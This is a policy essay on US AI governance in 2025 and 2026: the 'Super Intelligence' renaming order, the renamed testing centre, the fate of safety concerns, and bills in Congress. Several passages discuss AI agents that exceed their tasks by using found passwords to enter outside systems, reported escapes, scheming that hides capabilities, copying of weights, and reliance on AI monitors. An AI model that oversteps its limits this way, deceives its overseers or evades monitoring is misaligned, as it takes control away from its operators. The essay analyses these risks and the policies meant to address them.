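Trump complained about the word "artificial" on July 23, 2025, while signing the three AI orders that accompanied the Action Plan. The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* quotes him as saying "I don't like anything that's artificial" and asking for a new name. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that this sounded at the time like one of his many improvised remarks. But that December Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" while signing his order against state AI laws, and on September 19, 2026 he polled his followers on Truth Social about "superior", "extreme" and "supreme".

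Three days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that all American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would say "super" from then on. *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026) reports that he said the old name made the technology seem "fake". He wasn't sure that anyone would follow him. "Let's see if I have any power", he told the assembly. "Maybe I do, and maybe I don't."

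In a further online vote after the speech, 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump signed the order a week after the speech and cited no other consultation in it.

### What the order requires, and what it leaves alone

In Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the term "artificial intelligence" in any applicable setting. Agencies can't follow that everywhere, because they carry out laws that use the old term.

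Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Trump applied "Super Intelligence" to whatever federal law already defines as AI, rather than writing a new definition. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The lending model that turns down applicants from one ethnic group easily fits this definition, since it makes recommendations for a purpose the bank has chosen.

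The order could still lead to a change in the legal definition. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a federal definition of SI for Congress to enact, along with any changes to the existing definition of AI. The deadline fell on November 28, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it.

His choice of definition would matter much more than the new name has so far. If he kept the present definition, SI would be a synonym for AI and the law would work as before. If he limited SI to the most capable systems, most of what agencies now call SI would no longer count. Congress would then have to decide whether existing laws should cover the narrower group or everything they cover today. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, lists several laws that this could affect, including those that authorise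 NIST's work on AI standards and federal AI research.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote in early December that, starting the next year, Congress would use "SI" only for large language models at or close to "the high bar of super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

Companies have to deal with both terms. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that SI and AI may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal or practical context. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government says. A company that sells fraud-detection software to both a federal agency and the state of California, for example, may therefore have to call it SI in one set of documents and AI in the other, and somebody has to check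 that the two descriptions mean the same thing.

### The testing centre, line by line

The order led NIST to rename CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by November 2026. The table compares the mission on the center's web page with the one the Department of Commerce published in June 2025.

| Part of the mission | June 2025 | November 2026 | Did the duty change? |
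| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General role | Main contact for industry on "commercial AI systems" | The same, for "commercial SI systems" | No |
| Guidelines and standards | "security of AI systems"; helps industry together with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organisations | "security of SI systems"; helps industry together with "NIST staff" | No, but the partner is less specific |
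| Agreements and tests | "AI developers", "AI capabilities" | "SI developers", "SI capabilities" | No |
| Comparing countries | "adversary AI systems", "foreign AI systems", "AI competition" | "adversary SI systems", "foreign SI systems", "SI competition" | No |
| Flaws and foreign influence | "adversaries' AI systems" | "adversaries' SI systems" | No |
| Work with other agencies | Defence, energy, homeland security, intelligence and the White House science office | The same words | No |
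| Work abroad | US dominance of "international AI standards", with the Information Technology Laboratory | US dominance of "international SI standards", with "NIST staff" | No |

NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" nine times. The only other substantive change was the removal of the Information Technology Laboratory from two lines, which may be unrelated to the order. The centre still focuses on "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples, and still looks for hidden malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. The new wording makes the centre no more or less likely to test whether an agent will log in with a password nobody gave it.

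NIST also left "Department of Defense" in the list of partners, although Trump had ordered the department renamed the Department of War. This suggests that somebody replaced one term and did not otherwise rewrite the mission.

NIST changed the centre's own name more than it had to. It moved "Innovation" ahead of "Standards" and added "Advancing", when it could have just replaced "AI" with "SI". The new acronym, CAISSI, is very close to the old one and still contains the letters "AI", which now stand for "Advancing Innovation".

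### One word for two things

Giella notes that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump writes it as two capitalized words. Listeners can't hear the difference, and readers can easily miss it. The table shows how the term's meaning changes three invented sentences.

| Sentence | With the researchers' meaning | With the order's meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
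| "Super intelligence could escape human control." | A warning about systems far more capable than people | A claim about all AI, including spam filters |
| "The government has used super intelligence for years." | An astonishing disclosure | An ordinary fact about office software |
| "Congress should ban super intelligence." | A proposal to stop one kind of AI | A proposal to stop all of it |

The two sentences use "superintelligence" in different senses, so the second doesn't refute the first, though it can seem to. A listener who has met the term only in government announcements has no reason to notice the difference. If agencies have used Super Intelligence for years without a disaster, a warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction sounds foolish to that listener.

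The order's definition also leaves out the researchers' worst case. The legal text covers systems that work towards objectives people have defined. Jason Blazakis, in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), describes the central fear about superintelligence as a system whose goals diverge from ours, or that pursues its objectives in ways its creators never anticipated. Such a system would probably still count as AI in law, since people would have given it some objective to begin with.

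The confusion can also make the government sound more aggressive. When Trump discussed a new government website, he said "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" and added that there would probably be no second place. If he meant AI in general, this was the competitiveness language of the Action Plan. If he meant AI beyond human ability, it sounded like the kind of bid for superintelligence that Hendrycks and Khoja expect rival states to sabotage.

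On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House announces that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. Lower down, it repeats the Action Plan's claim about the largest AI ecosystem, with "SI" in place of "AI". This makes the harmless reading, that Super Intelligence is just a new name for AI, much more likely. Chinese analysts can presumably work this out, but a country that wants to avoid frightening its rivals would not normally choose the more alarming term.

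The order could also complicate efforts to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for Congress to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence. Congress can still pass such a law, and a bill that defines superintelligence would keep that definition whatever the president calls AI. A bill without a careful definition would face more difficulty, especially if Congress had already defined SI broadly. The political difficulty comes sooner, because an opponent can say that Sanders wants to ban "SI" and let voters assume he means the chatbots on their phones.

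### Who took up the term

The State Department moved first. On the day of the UN speech, deputy assistant secretary Michael Drager told staff in the bureau that deals with international organisations to use the new term throughout their documents and positions. Kratsios used it at the UN Security Council the next day, in a speech where he also argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. By October 20, an internal cable had extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles across the department, but kept the old term in legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

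The change had reached the Pentagon by mid-November. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate.

Giella found that officials mostly complied, but their documents were often inconsistent. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the 12 projects from one of its offices had "AI" in their names, including "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" (AXIS).

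On November 13, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might have caused the failure. Mullin first corrected the term, saying "We call it 'SI' around here, remember", and then said he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

Some company leaders adopted the term quickly. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on Meta's earnings call, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended it in an interview. They had reasons to please a president who called people who kept the old name "THE ENEMY!", and "super" is also a flattering word for a product. But while Zuckerberg now used the term for AI in general, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, still used "superintelligence" in the older sense, as something to fear. He warned that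 it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system 1,000 times smarter than they are.

### Is "super" more accurate?

Trump's main argument is that the old name understates what the technology can do. He wrote in the order that today's frontier systems far exceed what anyone envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also objects that the name implies the tools merely copy human thinking, as Stanciuc reports. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that the new term recognises a shift already under way from specialised algorithms to more versatile systems.

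This is a reasonable argument for giving frontier models their own name, but a weak one for the order, which applies the same name to a frontier model and to a simple program that sorts job applications. Lieu's usage fits Trump's reasoning about capability better than Trump's own definition does, because Lieu would reserve the term for systems that are capable enough to merit it, or nearly so.

The complaint that "artificial" means fake is weaker, because the word can also mean made by people, as with an artificial heart, which does pump blood. A more serious problem with "artificial intelligence" is that it covers too many kinds of system, but "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the same range.

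Critics disagree about whether the change matters. Hendrix connects it to Trump's wish to appear dominant. Blazakis thinks Trump has entered a dispute over where AI is heading. Optimists take "superintelligence" as a promise of abundance, while others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, take it as a threat of extinction. Blazakis is right that the word carries both meanings, but the order uses it only in the optimists' sense, referring to "limitless opportunities". It is unclear whether repeating the word will make the public more relaxed about superintelligence or more alarmed about ordinary AI. Early reactions to Mullin were mostly ridicule.

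### The two renamings compared

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of one small centre and changed its work at the same time. Trump's 2026 order changed the name of the technology across the whole executive branch but left the centre's duties the same. Officials could still write "SI safety" or "SI alignment" under the order, and the accord published the same day includes a promise to develop the technology "safely".

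The difference isn't complete, because safety advocates already used "superintelligence" for systems that may one day be beyond anyone's control. Officials now have to use nearly the same word for all AI, so a federal scientist who wants to warn about such systems needs a longer description, such as "SI that surpasses human abilities". This is inconvenient, but it doesn't prevent the warning. Trump gave a mild warning himself on December 4, while explaining why he preferred the new name. "Sometimes it might be too super", he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

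## Which safety concerns were dropped, which survived and which returned?

Officials never stopped citing weapons and cyberattacks as AI risks, and the government kept testing models for both risks. In 2025 the White House stopped treating discrimination and misinformation as AI risks, although older laws and some work on fake media still cover parts of them. Mentions of alignment and loss of control nearly disappeared that year, then returned in autumn 2026 in promises and guidance that no law enforces. Extinction now appears mainly in bills that Congress hasn't passed.

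### Three kinds of survival

Counting words would be misleading here, because a concern can survive in different ways:

- *The word remains*, along with work attached to it. Officials still talk about cyberattacks, and agencies still test models for the ability to carry them out.
- *The activity remains without the word.* CAISI's study of cheating models dealt with a central problem in alignment, but CAISI treated it as a problem of measurement.
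- *The word remains without a duty.* In the September 2026 accord, six companies promised to monitor the alignment of their models, and no agency can make them do it.

The table follows six concerns through official texts. The 2023 wording comes from Biden's Order 14110 and Harris's London speech, and the 2025 wording comes mostly from the Action Plan. The 2026 wording comes from Trump's June order, the accord, a policy framework the White House sent to Congress in March, and guidance three agencies published in October.

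| Concern | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Attached to it in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Lowering "the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "novel national security risks" | "advanced cyber capabilities"; "biosecurity, and chemical threats" | Voluntary government tests; screening of DNA orders by federally funded labs |
| Alignment | AI systems that "function as intended" | Research on "interpretability, control, and robustness" | "the capabilities and alignment of their models" | A company promise; a rule for the government's own national-security systems |
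| Loss of control | "evasion of human control or oversight" | "AI control systems", as a research topic | "SI control incident" | Ten voluntary practices for developers |
| Extinction | "existential threats" | "an existential threat to reliable AI", meaning DEI | None | None |
| Discrimination | "advancing equity and civil rights" | An instruction to delete "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" | None | General civil-rights law; checks on agencies' own AI |
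| Misinformation | "disinformation" | An instruction to delete "misinformation" | A request to stop officials pressing AI companies over content | Measures against deepfakes and fraud |

These documents differ in purpose and length. A word's absence from the accord, which has one page of text, means less than its absence from the Action Plan, in which the Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations.

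### Weapons and hacking

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* warns that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Biden administration shared this concern, but the plan gives a new reason for testing American models. It argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have. By this reasoning, testing whether an American model can help someone make nerve gas also helps officials anticipate what China's next models could do, so even officials concerned only with China have a reason to run the test.

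The government still names weapons as an AI risk and still works on that risk itself, but it no longer requires developers to report the results of weapons-related tests, as Executive Order 14110 did. Since January 2025, developers have taken part in government tests by agreement.

Trump's Action Plan also proposed stricter screening of DNA orders. Somebody who gets a recipe for a virus from a chatbot may still need to order the DNA, so the companies that make it can check what customers are ordering and who they are. The plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that make these checks, and for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". A year later, the Wilson Center found no government-wide rule of this kind. A 2024 framework that Biden had called for in Order 14110 still applied, although the order itself was no longer in force. That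 framework relies on suppliers attesting that they follow the screening practices. The Wilson Center also found no sign of the planned system for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers, though it noted that some of the work may be secret.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to ensure that national-security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models (White House, 2026). But in the same document, it asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

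### Interpretability, control and robustness

One passage of the Action Plan asks for research that AI safety advocates had wanted for years. Its authors acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. They called for breakthroughs in three fields but didn't define them. Researchers generally use the terms as follows:

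- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and how that leads to its outputs. Researchers might look for the internal activity that precedes an agent's decision to try a password nobody gave it.
- Control means monitoring and restricting a system so that it can't do serious harm even if its goals are wrong. A company might make the agent wait for approval before it logs in anywhere new.
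- Robustness means that a system keeps working properly in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The plan asks in particular for adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs that somebody has designed to make a system fail, such as hidden instructions in an email.

Adversarial robustness deals with attackers, but the other two fields deal with systems that might go wrong by themselves, so the administration was asking for alignment research without calling it that. Its stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and the White House wanted to use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". This military motive could affect which projects get money, because an army needs to know that its own systems will follow orders and has less need to know whether a shopping assistant deceives its users. But a method that reveals deception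 in one language model may well work in another.

The plan gave agencies three tasks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's long-term research, was to lead a technology programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The White House science office was to prioritise the three fields in a new national research plan. Several agencies were to organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". The term "use control" comes from nuclear weapons, where it means preventing unauthorised use. An AI system with excellent use control can still behave in ways its authorised users don't want.

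It is hard to identify a DARPA programme that resulted. By the Wilson Center's count in August 2026, the administration had completed seven of the plan's recommendations and partly carried out 54. Nine were in progress, and the Wilson Center couldn't verify the other 33 from public sources. Its review discusses CAISI's tests at some length but describes no new programme on interpretability or control. DARPA does some classified work, so the research may exist without having been made public. Until a programme can be identified, this passage is much stronger evidence of what officials knew about AI's unsolved problems than of what they did about them.

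A less noticed passage of the plan had a clearer result. It asked NIST to help incident-response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and computer failures, prepare for AI failures. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026. NIST's report on it, announced in November, covers attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The summer's incidents, in which companies' agents broke into outside systems, made the subject urgent. But the administration had already asked for work on it, and NIST held the workshop before most of the incidents happened.

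### Loss of control as an "incident"

On October 16, 2026, the renamed testing centre, CAISSI, published guidance with the NSA and CISA that gives loss of control an official name again. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set to define the task or keep people in charge. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

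The agent that finds a password while fixing a bug fits this definition closely. Nobody told it to log in to another system and change files there, and its operator had at least implied that it should only fix the bug. If a monitor had stopped it just before it used the password, that would count as a "near-miss", which the agencies also want companies to study. If an attacker had hidden an instruction to use the password in the program's documentation, the case would fall outside the definition.

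In a footnote, the agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. This closely matches the old rule of thumb for separating safety from security. Three security-focused bodies had thus defined a safety problem in a document with "cybersecurity" at the top. They also noted that a control incident need not involve hacking, since an agent could make an unauthorised payment or move a machine it wasn't supposed to touch.

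The ten voluntary practices range from preparation to public reporting. Companies should give agents only the access they need, state the limits of each task clearly, and assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in their surroundings. They should also be able to shut an agent down quickly, check its containment before restarting it, and notify the government when something goes wrong.

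Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors during tests because the records are too large for people to read. Johnson also reports that many researchers at these companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. If they are right, escapes are much more common than the few disclosed cases suggest.

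In a press release on the guidance, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more simply, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. This description omits that the guidance excludes agents hijacked by an attacker, which also act outside the user's intent, and includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A company that had read only the press release might not record an agent breaking into another part of the company's network.

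The October 2026 guidance describes the danger of AI evading human control better than Biden's Executive Order 14110 did, but it requires less of companies. The order only named evading human control as a dangerous ability, but it made reporting mandatory. The guidance gives a usable definition, covers training as well as testing, and asks companies to tell the government about actual failures, but compliance is voluntary.

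The guidance also focuses on what agents do and covers little of why they do it. A company can follow all ten practices with an agent whose goals are badly wrong, as long as the agent can't escape. This focus is sensible for an incident team, which has to stop the agent before anyone understands it. Changing the agent's goals is a task for alignment research, where the government has only the Action Plan's request and the companies' promise to monitor themselves.

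### Extinction

American officials had never said much about extinction, and both Harris and Trump used the word "existential" loosely. In November 2023 the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the British government's summit, which said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Neither the June 2026 order nor the accord mentions human extinction as a risk.

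Some of the worry about losing control of AI survives in technical instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. Researchers who write about extinction have long feared this, because people can't switch off a system if they don't know where its copies are running. Biden's officials had also asked for tests of self-replication. The instruction could probably appear in an official document in 2026 because a security engineer can follow it without having a view on whether AI threatens humanity's survival.

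### NIST's risk framework

In the Action Plan's best-known deletion, the White House told NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

Misinformation, climate change and diversity are not equally prominent in NIST's framework. Its summary doesn't mention misinformation, though NIST discusses false information in a 2024 companion guide on generative AI. The summary refers to the environment, the planet and sustainability, but not to climate change by name. In the main part of the framework, under "govern", NIST recommends giving priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when managing AI risks.

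That action is about who works on AI risk. Other parts of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) cover fairness in AI systems, such as whether a bank's model treats applicants fairly. The framework warns that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and lists fairness, including the management of harmful biases, among the features of trustworthy AI. If NIST reads its instruction narrowly, it can delete the workforce action and keep the advice that applies to lending models. But if it takes "equity" to cover any comparison between groups, the new version may no longer advise banks to check their models for unfair treatment.

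By August 2026, more than a year after the instruction, NIST had posted a notice that it was revising the framework, but its website still showed the 2023 text. The words had survived only because the revision was unfinished. Since the framework was always voluntary, deleting them would remove advice but not change any legal duties.

### The loan applicant

The law against racial discrimination in lending is decades older than the AI policy debate, and it applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Trump weakened its enforcement in April 2025, when he told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another without good reason. This is the kind of discrimination a lending model is most likely to produce. A model that isn't given applicants' ethnicity can still turn down one group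 more often because it relies on postcodes.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a guide for its examiners on banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to look at how AI affects the risks they already review, such as credit risk and compliance with the law, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. The guide mainly covers generative AI and agents, while simpler models fall under the regulator's general principles on model risk. A biased lending model is therefore still a possible compliance problem, but examiners would handle it under banking rules rather than as an AI safety issue.

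The federal government also kept some checks on its own AI systems. The Trump administration's revised memorandum on how agencies use AI, M-25-21 of April 2025, still requires them to test and assess "high-impact" AI, including systems that significantly affect people's civil rights or their access to credit, housing or jobs. An agency would have to assess a model before using it to approve federal loans, but the memorandum does not apply to private banks.

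The White House's March 2026 framework doesn't mention discrimination. It would let states keep enforcing general laws, including consumer protection laws, but they could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI. A state could still sue a bank for discriminating, but a state law requiring banks to audit their lending models for bias would be more likely to be blocked, since it puts a burden on AI that human loan officers don't face.

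Like Trump's officials, OpenAI separated discrimination from safety. Its June 2026 proposal for federal law treated safety as preventing catastrophes, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, called this the most consequential framing choice in the proposal because it leaves out discrimination, privacy and fraud. Khan thought the choice was defensible, since catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but also convenient for OpenAI, whose everyday compliance costs come mostly from the omitted harms.

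### Misinformation and fakes

The administration dropped misinformation as a concern where it meant false or misleading political claims, but kept measures against fakes that harm an identifiable person. In the Action Plan, officials asked NIST to consider turning its programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline, and suggested new standards for courts dealing with fabricated evidence. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to strengthen efforts against AI impersonation scams that target older people. It also asked Congress to consider protecting people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised digital copies, with exceptions for parody, satire and news.

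One measure, the Take It Down Act, is compulsory. The law, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Trump administration therefore has a stronger rule against this harm from AI than any in Biden's order.

For political content, the administration wanted to restrict the government instead. In its March framework, it asked Congress to stop federal officials from coercing AI companies to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress if officials try. Read literally, the principle could also conflict with Trump's own order on "woke AI", which uses federal contracts to influence models' output.

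### Congress

Members of Congress, including Republicans, kept using words that the White House avoided. The table shows where four measures stood in early December 2026. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

| Measure | Sponsors | What it would do, or does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers take part in federal tests, including for loss of control | Sent to committee in September 2025; not passed |
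| AI Futures Steering Committee | Part of the 2026 defence authorization | Makes the Pentagon plan for much more advanced AI | Law since December 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Set national rules for AI | Discussion draft from June 2026; not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Outlaw superintelligence | Introduced in September 2026; not passed |

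Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, put loss of control at the centre of their bill. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", including those in which a system breaks its operators' rules, pursues goals they didn't intend, goes "beyond the scope intended" or resists being shut down. The agent with the found password fits at least one of these. The bill also defines "scheming behavior" as a system deceiving the people in charge of it, for example by hiding what it can do.

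The bill's definition of loss of control is very broad. Only the last of its seven items mentions harm, so a chatbot that answers in English when told to use French would count as losing control. The agencies' October 2026 definition avoids this by requiring a significant action that compromises the operator's limits. The breadth would matter more if the bill penalized each incident, but it uses the definition to decide what the Energy Department should test for.

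The tests would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Its developer would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, possibly including the weights and training data. Releasing a model without doing so would cost the developer at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require a model to pass, so a company that cooperated fully could release one that had schemed throughout its tests.

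Hawley and Blumenthal left that question for later. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements. It would also assess whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity" and propose ways to manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". No official document from Trump's White House contains anything similar. The senators define superintelligence as AI that can work alone for long periods on broad goals, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. This definition is broader than most researchers', since a system would only have to match people. The last action recorded on Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, was the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

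Jay Obernolte, who also wanted to write CAISI into law, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. U.S. Congress' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill text dated July 22 on Trahan's website, uses the term "catastrophic risk". One of its definitions compares a frontier model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risks, considering how likely and how large each is.

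Weighing risks against benefits this way is reasonable in principle, but the answer depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a model's failure could kill a million people. If the chance of failure is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and if it is one in 100,000, the expected loss is ten. The benefits might outweigh an expected loss of ten lives but not 1,000. Khan notes that no accepted method exists for measuring loss of control, so two honest evaluators could easily differ by a factor of 100.

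Only one of the four measures is in force, and it is the narrowest. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must study paths to artificial general intelligence, assess what rivals are doing, and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt, govern and reduce the risks of systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027. Unlike the accord, the law requires officials to consider very advanced AI, but it gives them no authority over the companies building it.

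The most far-reaching bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The objection is about the precursor traits, which have to cover systems less capable than superintelligence if the ban is to stop superintelligence from being built. Casar has since named as a priority for the next Congress a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

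## Did the national-security framing help or harm the case for AI safety?

The national-security framing probably helped preserve government testing of AI in 2025, when many officials disliked anything called safety. It did less to address dangers that involve no enemy, such as an AI agent that exceeds its task. Much of the harm that critics describe comes from a related claim, that America is racing China and must not slow down. Officials and advocates often made both claims together, so their effects are hard to separate.

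### What the framing may have gained

In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute seemed about to lose most of its staff. Four months later Lutnick kept it under a new name and gave national security as a reason for its tests. New model capabilities can't explain that decision, because Anthropic didn't launch Mythos Preview until ten months later. But the timing doesn't show that advocates persuaded him. Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing in January, before anyone called the planned cuts a gift to China. The institute had also been chairing a taskforce of defence and energy agencies since November 2024, so if security language saved it, Biden's officials may deserve more credit than the advocates.

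AI safety has support from both parties, but security explains only part of it. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's MAGA movement urged the president in May 2026 to make testing of advanced models mandatory. They attribute the request to the movement's deep suspicion of Silicon Valley, which is a populist motive. Voters' support doesn't seem to depend on a foreign enemy either. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), majorities across party lines said that companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep control of them. AIPI is an advocacy group, but its question was about loss of control and did not mention China.

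The link between framing and classified expertise is clearer. Testers need someone who knows how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody do so, and such people work behind security clearances. The agencies that employ them would be unlikely to assign them to study biased lending. But Biden had already arranged for classified tests in 2024, and the NSA got its larger role only after Mythos. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos's cyber risks, according to Fortune (2026). A model that can find flaws in banks' software would have worried a Treasury secretary whatever words advocates used. The security framing may have influenced which agencies responded, but Mythos better explains the timing.

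### The order that stalled in May

In May 2026, the national-security framing did little to protect a proposal once somebody argued that it would help China. Trump was due to sign an order on AI "innovation and security" on May 21. Most of the leaked draft concerned the government's own cyber defences, and its review of new models was voluntary. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington.

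David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, had phoned the president that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that he passed on industry worries that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. Another source called the order "just something doomers wanted".

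The order's drafters had avoided safety vocabulary and explicitly banned licensing. Opponents still treated the order as a disguised safety measure, and a competitiveness argument prevailed over a security argument. Trump signed a version 12 days later, on June 2, but it was weaker. The draft had contemplated a 90-day window before release, while the signed order gives the government at most 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Frazier and Rozenshtein had concluded in May that voluntary rules were the most this administration would adopt, not a minimum it would build on. The September accord and the December deadlines were also voluntary.

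### Does talk of a race lower the standard of safety?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that rhetoric about an AI race has let technology companies and AI safety groups decide how much danger the public should accept. In older fields of engineering, the public first decides, through its legislatures and regulators, how much risk it will tolerate from a particular technology. Experts express this as a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act, and the developer then has to produce evidence that the system stays below it.

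Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also set limits for single safeguards. At the lowest of four standard levels, a safeguard may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, between 0.001% and 0.01%. If a company's agent tried 10,000 times to use passwords nobody gave it, a control meant to stop it would fail between 100 and 1,000 times at the lowest level and at most once at the highest.

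American AI policy has no comparable number, because a company may release a model even if it crosses the threshold in Trump's June 2026 order. Khlaaf and West say that companies have filled this gap with "safety revisionism", in which they keep the trusted terms of safety engineering but change the terms' meanings. Their main example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use. Some AI companies use the term for arguments about a model's general capabilities that specify no use and no agreed threshold.

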